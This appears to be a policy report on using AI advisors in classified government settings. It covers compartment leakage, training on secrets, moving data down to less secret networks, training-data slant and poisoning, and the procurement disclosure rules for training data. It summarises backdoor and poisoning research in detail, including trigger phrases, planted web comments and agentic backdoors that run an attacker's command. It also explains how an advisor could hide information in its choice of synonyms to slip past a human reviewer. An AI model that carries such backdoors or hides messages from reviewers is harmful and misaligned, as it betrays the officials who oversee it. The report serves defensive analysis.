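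According to an Air Force notice, the existing classification process has high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. When documents are over-classified, an AI advisor's filter will hide useful ones from people who should have them. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said that automation could reduce such mistakes but could also make new ones faster. Allies with weaker security might then receive information that the department never meant to share.

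If the system gave too low a label to one page in 1,000, clearing the backlog would expose 140,000 pages. Human reviewers might do worse, so the trial should compare the two on documents whose labels experienced officers have already agreed on. It should also count under-classification and over-classification separately, because a system could lower its total error rate by releasing too much.

### Training models on classified data

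Filters work because secrets stay in documents that software can withhold. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls this a significant leap, because until then models on classified networks had read such data only when answering questions. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

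Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

These measures protect secrets from the public and mostly from the company, but they do much less to separate one government user from another. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that staff could obtain information above their clearance if the whole department used one model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Brian Raymond, the chief executive of Unstructured and another former CIA analyst, told German that compartmentalisation "goes out the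 window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. Raymond's company sells the alternative, but the objection follows from the way models store information, because no one can attach a compartment label to a fact that is spread across billions of weights.

Developers can train a model to refuse questions outside a user's compartment, but it will sometimes answer them anyway. If 10,000 users each ask one such question a month and the model wrongly answers one in 1,000, it will disclose ten secrets a month. The safe rule is to treat the model like any other product of combined sources, classifying it at the highest level found in its training data and assigning it to every compartment found there. A model trained on eight compartments would be available only to people with access to all eight, probably very few.

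Training a separate model for each compartment avoids this, but covering the 21 labels in Sandhu's example could take up to 21 versions, and staff would have to retest all of them after each update. A model trained on only one compartment could not answer a question that needed information from two. Withdrawing a report would also be difficult. When the CIA retracted or revised 19 intelligence products, staff could in principle find and delete every copy in a document collection. A model trained on those products would need retraining, possibly from a version saved before they were used.

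The best argument for training a model on classified material is that general-purpose models contain little information about intelligence work. Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, makes this argument in AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*. Stackpole proposes training a model first on unclassified military text, then, within an air-gapped system, on selected classified libraries, and finally on corrections from cleared analysts. To prevent fabricated answers, the model would have to find and cite classified documents that contain the answer instead of relying on its training.

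That last requirement weakens the case for training a model on secrets. If every fact must come from a retrieved document, training on the facts brings less benefit and adds a risk of leaks. The model might still learn useful skills, such as how to read a cable or weigh two intercepts, but developers could teach many of these with invented examples in the format of real reports. An agency that wants to train on secrets should first show that a model trained on invented examples performs noticeably worse on the agency's own tasks.

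Outsiders cannot easily follow what has happened to the plan. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. Many are heavily redacted, but they show that four companies agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes for the department under contracts worth up to $200 million each. The prototypes became the basis for tools now on classified networks. In July 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards. None of these accounts reports that training on classified data has begun.

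### Moving information down to a less secret network

Sometimes a secret has to reach people without a clearance, such as border guards who need to know about the two battalions. Sandhu describes the usual solution as an exception to the secrecy rules, in which information may move down only through a process that removes the sensitive parts. Such a transfer could take four steps:

1. An analyst writes a version without source details. "A railway clerk saw two battalions arrive on 2 March" becomes "two battalions arrived in early March".
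2. Software converts the file to plain text, which removes hidden data, and searches it for classification markings and informants' names.
3. A second officer, cleared to read the original, compares the two versions and approves the release.
4. The gateway between the networks records the approval and sends only the approved text.

An advisor could draft the first version quickly, but one under an attacker's influence could hide information in the wording. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choices can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one name from a list of a million. The second officer would see only normal prose. For the most sensitive sources, a person should write the text, or the advisor should only fill in a form. A form that offers a choice of ten locations, seven dates and five ranges for the number of troops allows only 350 different messages.

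### Harmless items that add up to a secret

Combining labels works when an answer is no more sensitive than its most sensitive source. Suppose three unclassified documents show that a naval base has ordered food for 200 extra people, cancelled leave for its divers and booked a crane for 9 March. Together they may reveal a secret submarine repair. The software would label an answer based on all three as unclassified, because each source is unclassified.

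Wallin warned Lawrence that faster declassification could make this problem worse, since an adversary can assemble secrets from released pieces. Reviewers cannot check every combination, because a collection of 40,000 documents contains about 800 million pairs and many more groups of three. AI makes the search much easier for an adversary, who can give the same public documents to its own model.

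The "Chinese Wall" policy that Sandhu describes, which comes from commercial consulting, offers a partial defence. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential files loses access to those of every other bank. An agency could stop a user who has retrieved the diving schedule from retrieving the crane bookings. Such a rule hinders a single careless or dishonest user, but two users can still pool what they find, and it has no effect on documents that are already public.

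The agency can also test a release before making it. Suppose it plans to declassify 500 maintenance records. A cleared team working on an isolated system gives a capable model those records and everything already public about the base, and asks it to work out what the navy is repairing and when. The team then repeats the questions without the new records. If the model identifies the submarine only when it has the new records, the team can remove them one at a time until the model can no longer identify it. The model's failure to identify the submarine does not prove the release is safe, because an adversary may have a better model or other documents.

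## What an air-gapped model has absorbed from the open web

A classified network can check every user's clearance and take in outside text only through a one-way link, yet still run a model trained on the open web. Staff install a commercial model by copying its weights onto the network, and the copy keeps everything the original learned in training.

Blocking a website keeps its material out of live search results, but it doesn't remove what a model has already absorbed in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit, argues that the only cure for poisoned training data is to retrain the whole model at great expense. That is probably too strong, because further training weakens some planted behaviours, but few agencies have the data or staff even for that.

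### Three residues

The open web can leave outdated knowledge, slant and deliberate poison in a model.

| Residue | How it gets into the weights | What an official might see |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | The developer stops gathering text on some date, and events continue | The advisor names a defence minister who left office last year |
| Slant from lopsided coverage | One side publishes much more than the others, or makes its text easier to collect | The advisor describes a border dispute in one government's terms, perhaps without a single false statement |
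| Deliberate poisoning | Someone publishes text in order to change a model | The advisor repeats a planted claim, or behaves oddly when a particular phrase appears |

Whether an article counts as slant or poisoning depends on its publisher's intent, which outsiders often can't establish. The Russian broadcaster RT has human readers and would publish much the same articles if language models didn't exist. The Pravda network has very few human readers, so its articles are more likely aimed at models. Answers from a model trained on either source may mislead an official.

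### Outdated knowledge and the risk in updating it

Suppose a model's training text ends 18 months before an agency installs it, and the agency then uses it for two years. If a quarter of the senior officials in a neighbouring government are replaced each year, only about 15 of the 40 the model can name will still be in post at the end of those two years. A collection of current documents corrects this only for the subjects it covers.

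An early cut-off date keeps later Pravda articles out of a model's training data. The training text for Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, ends in December 2023, so it cannot include the millions of articles that Pravda published in 2024. A newer model will have information on more of the current ministers, but its developer will have had more chances to collect Pravda's articles.

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when some of that text is false. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible error, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal or that gold has the atomic number 78. They wrote both versions as encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and other kinds of text. Then they continued training four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion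 weights, and varied the share of texts that gave the false version.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The study's abstract applies the 55% figure to everything from 50% upwards, which overstates the result at 50%. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones. Early in the poisoned training, they could also justify their errors fluently, for example by explaining that helium has four protons.

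The update for these models contained only texts about the 52 facts. A real update would also include much unrelated material, which might weaken the effect. On an obscure subject, though, most of the new text may come from one hostile publisher, so the false share could be closer to 90% than to 10%. Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so an agency shouldn't assume that a model's firmest knowledge is safe. Before updating an isolated model, staff should check the new text at least as carefully as documents for the collection, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

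### Slant from lopsided coverage

Russian state outlets write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two countries' government-controlled outlets in web text that developers use to train models. It found 215,984 English articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1. Independent newspapers also cover Crimea, so the overall balance is much less extreme. But when the researchers sorted the two sets of articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained only articles from the Russian outlets.

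Publishers who oppose propaganda can make the imbalance worse by blocking the programs that collect web pages. Li and colleagues define state media broadly, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in English web text in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. Most of the final jump to 93% came after independent outlets began blocking those programs. The independent outlets' page count fell several-fold, while the controlled outlets' count changed far less.

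The 93% figure covers only state media, which made up 0.2% to 0.6% of all the English pages. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year. With the 2022 classifications, the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on using the 2025 ones.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, controlled outlets published nearly 60% of that material, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages and 5% of all Belarusian pages. A ministry that needs an advisor for such a language may have no model trained on much better text.

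*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that together provide the best evidence that state media change a model's answers. The researchers gathered about 730,000 Chinese articles that the government had scripted or promoted, then looked for long matching passages in an open training dataset. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

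Waight and colleagues then trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights further. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

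Commercial models show a similar pattern. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose that answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models tended to favour the government more in the local language when the country's press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in a later test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries.

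The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. People who live under censorship may write favourably about their leaders for many reasons, and a model could pick up that tone from their writing without being trained on any state outlet. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they rely on the combined evidence. Their case is strong for China, where the training experiment shows how the effect could arise, but weaker for the other countries, where they ran no such experiment. They believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Even so, an official who asks about a neighbouring country's president in that country's language may get a more favourable answer than a colleague who asks the same air-gapped model in English.

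The amount of slant also depends on the developer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses other opinions on those topics, so the text makes the official view look more widely held than it is. Such a model may know less about the Russian government's arguments, but an agency can add that government's statements to the collection, where they carry a label.

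### Which propaganda got in

Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many, although their count includes repeat copies from different releases. Russia's acknowledged outlets therefore supply much more English training text than the covert Pravda network.

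A page in the archive doesn't necessarily reach a model, because developers filter the text first. To look for material that got through, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | In the Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 with false claims about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
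| "Reliable Russian News", a site run by Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but no article text in those DFRLab checked | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One about a Chinese state television documentary reproduced almost word for word |
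| Pravda articles | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

The Glassbridge articles are missing from Common Crawl's archive because the sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so it saved empty pages. Doppelgänger's pages did reach the archive, and Meta's filters may have removed them. But the model could have learned from them without memorising any article well enough to repeat it, so the test can't show that they had no effect.

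The RT result also does not show that the model treats the article as true. A base model, which has had no post-training, continues whatever text it receives, and a finished assistant built from the same weights might call the laboratory story false. DFRLab predicts that Pravda's growing presence will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible where other text is scarce, but the audit did not measure it.

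### 250 documents and a simple backdoor

Pravda's 40,000 pages are 160 times the 250 documents in a well-known poisoning result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

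The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text.

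So few documents were probably enough because clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so nothing else in training counteracts the response they teach. A planted claim about Taiwan would have to compete with everything else about Taiwan in the training data. Pravda's articles also cover many subjects, while all 250 documents taught the same response to the same phrase. An agency therefore can't use the result to estimate how many articles it would take to change a model's account of a border dispute.

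Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, adds that attackers struggle more to get chosen documents into the training data than to produce enough of them.

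### How many planted comments survive

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it would be for an attacker to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted ones in saved copies rather than on live sites, and ran those pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open set of training text.

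| Step | Share that passes | Left from 190,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The planted comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% | 255 |

Multiplying the three shares (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 documents to survive would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

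That number can overstate or understate the attacker's work. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. But a wider count by Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who could post only on those pages would have to try about 820,000 pages, and more if the sites' spam protection worked.

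The target of 250 documents may also be wrong, because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, matching that experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempts. The estimate also depends on one archive and one set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters could let through more or fewer comments.

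Some developers have a model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the poison that Souly and colleagues used, but keep most false statements written in ordinary prose. The false statements are the greater worry for a ministry that relies on written advice, because officials would notice gibberish immediately.

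### Why a preference faded and a trigger did not

Two of these research groups seem to disagree about whether larger models are safer. Graf and colleagues used planted text to train models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then gave them ordinary post-training on unpoisoned data. The planted text made the smallest model prefer the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often, and 7.4 points of that increase remained after post-training. In the largest model, the increase was 19 points, and only 2.6 remained.

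Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern. They planted a rule that made a model acting as a computer agent run an attacker's command whenever a request contained a certain kind of folder name. After three stages of clean post-training, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test requests with a model of 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

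| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they planted | A preference that affects ordinary questions | An action that follows a trigger |
| Poisoned text | 40 short texts, repeated many times | About 500,000 varied documents |
| Share of training text in the results above | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model size | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights |
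| What counts as success | The model gives the planted preference a higher probability than the alternative | The model issues the command at least once in 32 tries |
| Effect left after post-training | Smaller in larger models | Greater in larger models |

The difference is probably due mainly to what the researchers planted. Post-training teaches a model to answer ordinary questions, including comparisons, and larger models may learn more from it. Clean post-training contains no examples with the trigger, so it puts little pressure on the model to unlearn the response. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at retaining rare associations.

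Both groups used the same share of poisoned text, but the text itself differed too. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each preference, while Hu and colleagues described their rule in many kinds of document on thousands of technical topics. That variety may have taught the models a general rule rather than a few memorised sentences. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead of ordinary prose, the success rate in the largest model was only 3.2%.

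The 92.7% may be less alarming than it looks, because researchers counted a request as a success if the action occurred in any of 32 tries. An action that occurred in 8% of tries on every request would score about 93%. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs the command to run only once, but it doesn't mean that the model misbehaved nine times out of ten. The scoring can't explain why the rate rose with model size, because every model faced the same test.

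Hu and colleagues also used far more than a few hundred documents to get these results. They tried a smaller dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full 0.1%. They ran the small-dose test only once, and a dose 20 times larger gave 0.8%, so the exact 1.4% figure means little.

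The experiments therefore don't contradict each other. A larger model may lose more of a planted opinion during post-training and still keep a planted response to a trigger. An agency shouldn't take size as evidence of safety, or assume that a supplier's clean post-training has removed everything planted before it.

An air gap protects less against the folder-name trigger than against a rare string. The attacker has to get a rare string in front of the model, which an air gap makes harder, but a folder name can already be on the user's own computer. An air gap would still stop the command in this experiment from working, because it downloaded a program from the internet. A planted rule to leave a certain general out of every summary would need no connection, but Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command and don't know whether more flexible behaviour would last as well.

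### From the laboratory to a ministry's model

None of these researchers carried out a complete attack on a model like those governments use. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so their results assume that an attacker has already got past the filters. Graf and colleagues simulated how text gets from a website into training data, but the largest model they poisoned had 1.3 billion weights. Even the 13-billion-weight models in the backdoor study were about one-thirtieth the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested. The trends with model size differ in direction for different kinds of poison, and neither can safely be used to predict what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

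There is no confirmed public case of poisoned pretraining data affecting a government's AI advisor. The evidence for stale and slanted answers is much firmer. Every isolated model goes out of date, and researchers have measured slant in the commercial models that governments buy. An agency with limited time should deal with those answers first, since officials probably receive some every week.

An agency can't rule out planted triggers just because its model seems to work well. On standard tests of general ability before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5%, and the clean one scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to a separate set of ordinary requests. An agency that ran only those tests would have accepted them.

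## What buyers can require suppliers to disclose about training data

Ordinary tests can miss planted triggers, so an agency may want to examine the training text itself. Usually only the developer has that text, and how much the agency can learn about it depends on what the developer is willing or obliged to disclose.

### Six levels of disclosure

| What the supplier gives | What contamination a buyer could detect | What the buyer would miss |
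|---|---|---|
| A cut-off date for the training text | Outdated knowledge; the date also rules out campaigns that began later | Everything published before the date |
| A prose summary of the kinds of data | A gross imbalance, such as a small language learned mostly from news sites | Any particular publisher or document |
| The largest web domains | Heavy use of a big state outlet, such as RT | Small sites, and planted text on respectable sites |
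| The filtering rules | A known hostile network that no rule excludes; a subject that the developer removed | Whatever slipped past the rules |
| A searchable index of the text | Known false stories, sites and trigger phrases | Anything the buyer doesn't think to search for, and most paraphrases |
| The full data, under secrecy | All of the above, plus odd repetition that the buyer's own software finds | Poison that reads like ordinary text, and any data the supplier holds back |

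A single cut-off date can mislead because it often covers only pretraining. Post-training may use newer text, some of it written by other models trained on more recent web data. The agency should ask for a separate cut-off date for each training stage.

An index of the training data's full text is much more useful than a list of the sites it came from. Most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues traced was outside known government and news sites, so a buyer would have to search for its wording to find it.

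If the supplier hosts the searchable index of its training data, it can see what the agency searches for. When an analyst looks up an obscure general in a neighbouring army, the supplier learns that the government is interested in that general. The agency should therefore ask for a copy on its own network. Storage should be manageable. Meta reported training Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of text and fits on a few large hard drives. An index takes more space, but still a manageable amount.

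### Looking for 250 documents among 5 billion

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5 billion web pages and gives the agency a list of the 1,000 domains that supplied the most pages, the smallest of which supplied 400,000. Suppose also that an attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that was enough to create a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

If the attacker put all 250 on one new website, that site would be 1,600 times too small for the list. If the attacker posted one on each of 250 large forums, every forum might be on the list, but the buyer would see only the forums' names. The Pravda network would not appear either, even if the developer counted it as one site, because it has about 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl, a tenth of what the list requires.

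The list is more useful for detecting slant from large publishers, especially if the developer makes a separate list for each language. Government-controlled outlets publish about a tenth of Uyghur web pages, so they would be near the top of a Uyghur list but would probably not appear on a list for all languages combined.

Even with full access, staff could not find the 250 poisoned documents by reading. A random sample of 10,000 pages would have about one chance in 2,000 of containing any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, staff would need to read about 60 million pages, which would take one person roughly 100 years at ten seconds a page. They would also have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

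If an ally reports a trigger phrase after the agency has signed the contract, a search of the training data index takes seconds to find every document that contains it. An inspection before signing would have missed them because nobody knew the phrase yet. The agency therefore needs access to the index for as long as it uses the model.

### American purchasing rules

The main American rules on buying AI exempt the systems with the most sensitive uses. In April 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It only encourages agencies to "prioritize obtaining documentation that facilitates transparency and explainability". It does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to AI bought for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence,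 military command or classified information.

The second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), goes further. It requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling a language model: an acceptable use policy, "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Only the cards are likely to describe training data, and the "and/or" lets a supplier send a system card with little information about it.

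Agencies may also ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answer to the last question could reveal that a model was altered to satisfy a foreign censor. But Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data". National security systems are again exempt, though the memorandum encourages their owners to follow it. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

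The Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) began applying the memorandum to the department's own contracts and those of its nuclear security agency. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the US government's shared purchasing contracts, has since written a standard clause for language models. It issued the clause as a policy effective from 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests. Contractors must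 still supply, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). This requirement covers how a supplier tests its model but gives the buyer no clear right to see the training text.

An earlier draft of the clause barred contractors from embedding partisan judgements through "training data selection", according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). GSA dropped that ban from the final version and passed duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a cloud company hosts a model that someone else trained, the developer may therefore have no duties to the government under the clause, although the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

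The defence authorisation act for 2026 deals with poisoning more directly. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the defence secretary to write a security framework that covers supply-chain threats, including "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". It must also cover the data developers used to build a system, and defence contractors will have to follow it once the department adds it to its purchasing rules. The companion provision in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide policy on AI security by mid-June 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 August.

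Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that Congress set no deadline for implementing the Section 1513 framework. The law suggests building it on the Defense Department's existing program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, which the DoD CIO's office says is paused in its first phase. Even if finished, the framework would target tampering, so it might do nothing about a model that learned a slanted account from RT's ordinary articles.

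Two other provisions concern where AI and its data come from. Section 1532 bans DeepSeek and AI from certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban keeps out Chinese models, but American models are also trained on Chinese state text. Section 6602 is more relevant to intelligence agencies because it covers documentation of data provenance for the AI they use, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for parts of the act.

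### Europe, California and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires more public disclosure than any of the American purchasing rules. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the dates of web collection and the top 10% of domains by amount of text. Small companies may list fewer domains.

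If a developer collected text from 20 million domains, the top 10% would be 2 million names. An attacker's 250-page website might be among them, but nobody would know which name to look at. An agency can still check the list against its own file of hostile sites in a few minutes, so the summary is useful against known networks.

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry that buys a commercial model already on the European market can still read the public summary. The summary may not cover further training the supplier did for the ministry, so the contract should require a supplement.

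Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post "a high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of generative AI systems offered to Californians. The summary must state the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected them and whether they include copyrighted or AI-generated material. The law exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. Developers can comply in general terms, so two models trained on very different text could have nearly identical summaries.

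Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks developers who train on public data to record each page's address and the date and time they collected it. With that record, a developer can check a later report of poisoning against its own data. The code doesn't ask developers to show the record to customers, so a British agency that wants to see it would have to require that in its contract.

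### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so when someone finds a flaw in one, every user can check whether their software includes it. Several proposals would extend the idea to AI models and list datasets among the components.

The House version of the 2026 defence bill included such a requirement, according to *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (Friedman, 2025). The idea returned in June 2026 in an amendment that would have the Defense Department keep an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" (House Rules Committee, 2026). This would record who changed each component, when and why, and have a separate section for data, including training data. Suppliers wouldn't need to invent a format, because SPDX and CycloneDX, two existing formats for software parts lists, can describe models and datasets.

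Suppose an agency runs six models and learns that someone poisoned a public dataset of forum posts between January and March. If each model has a bill of materials listing the versions and hashes of its training datasets, staff can find within an hour that two of the six used the affected version. Without these lists, they would have to ask all six suppliers and wait for answers.

The list identifies datasets but does not show whether they are sound. The agency can learn from the entry "Common Crawl, November 2025" that the raw text included Pravda pages, but not whether any passed the developer's filters. The list may also be incomplete, because the supplier can include only the datasets it knows about. If one model wrote some of the training text for another, the list should include the first model's datasets too, and the developer may not know what they were.

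### The suppliers' objections

Suppliers regard how they choose and filter data as one of the main differences between competing models. Letson and colleagues explain that GSA recognised this in its June draft by stating that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. xAI made a similar argument when it sued California over AB 2013.

Copyright claims also give developers a strong reason to withhold their data sources or describe them vaguely, because a list of sources can show who might sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

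The security objection, that disclosure could help attackers, is more relevant to an intelligence agency. Because the filters behind Dolma 3 are public, Graf and colleagues could calculate how many planted comments would survive them, and an attacker could do the same. Disclosing exact collection dates would also help an attacker edit a page just before a developer copies it.

Some suppliers can't answer questions about training data because they resell or host models that others trained. PSC (2026), a trade association of contractors, said that GSA's draft would have passed unworkable duties down to developers of open-weight models. CGP (2026), another contractors' group, objected to an earlier draft's ban on foreign components, partly because American companies also train on data from international sources. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,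 comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also opposed parts of the revised draft.

Most of these objections apply to publication, which an agency doesn't need. Governments routinely keep contractors' secrets, and a small team with security clearances could inspect the data without revealing anything to rivals, authors or attackers. Secrecy doesn't remove the copyright risk, but the developer already holds the data, and a court can already order the developer to produce the relevant parts.

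In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data to check the proprietary systems it buys. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want department-wide purchasing standards for AI that supports military decisions, including standards for resistance to manipulation by adversaries. A supplier's signed assurance is weak evidence of such resistance, since the supplier may not know that someone has poisoned its data.

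Officials could misuse a right to inspect training data. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that nobody can be sure what GSA means by the term. An administration could use the same vagueness to demand that a supplier remove newspapers the administration dislikes from its training data. To make this harder, the contract can limit inspection to written questions about contamination and require the agency to log any request to remove a source and who made it.

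### Models with public training data

An agency can avoid much of this negotiation by choosing a model whose training data is already public. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's clause distinguishes fully open models, whose weights, code and training datasets are all public, from open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not.

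Most well-known "open" models, including Llama and Qwen, are only open-weight. A ministry can test one indefinitely on its own servers and still know no more about its training text than a ChatGPT user knows about ChatGPT's. GSA gives suppliers a modest reason to disclose more than the weights. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the developers of fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover models that are only open-weight.

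Fully open models include Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with up to 70 billion weights. They are less capable than the leading closed models. Their developers have much less computing power and can't use licensed or private text that they aren't free to publish.

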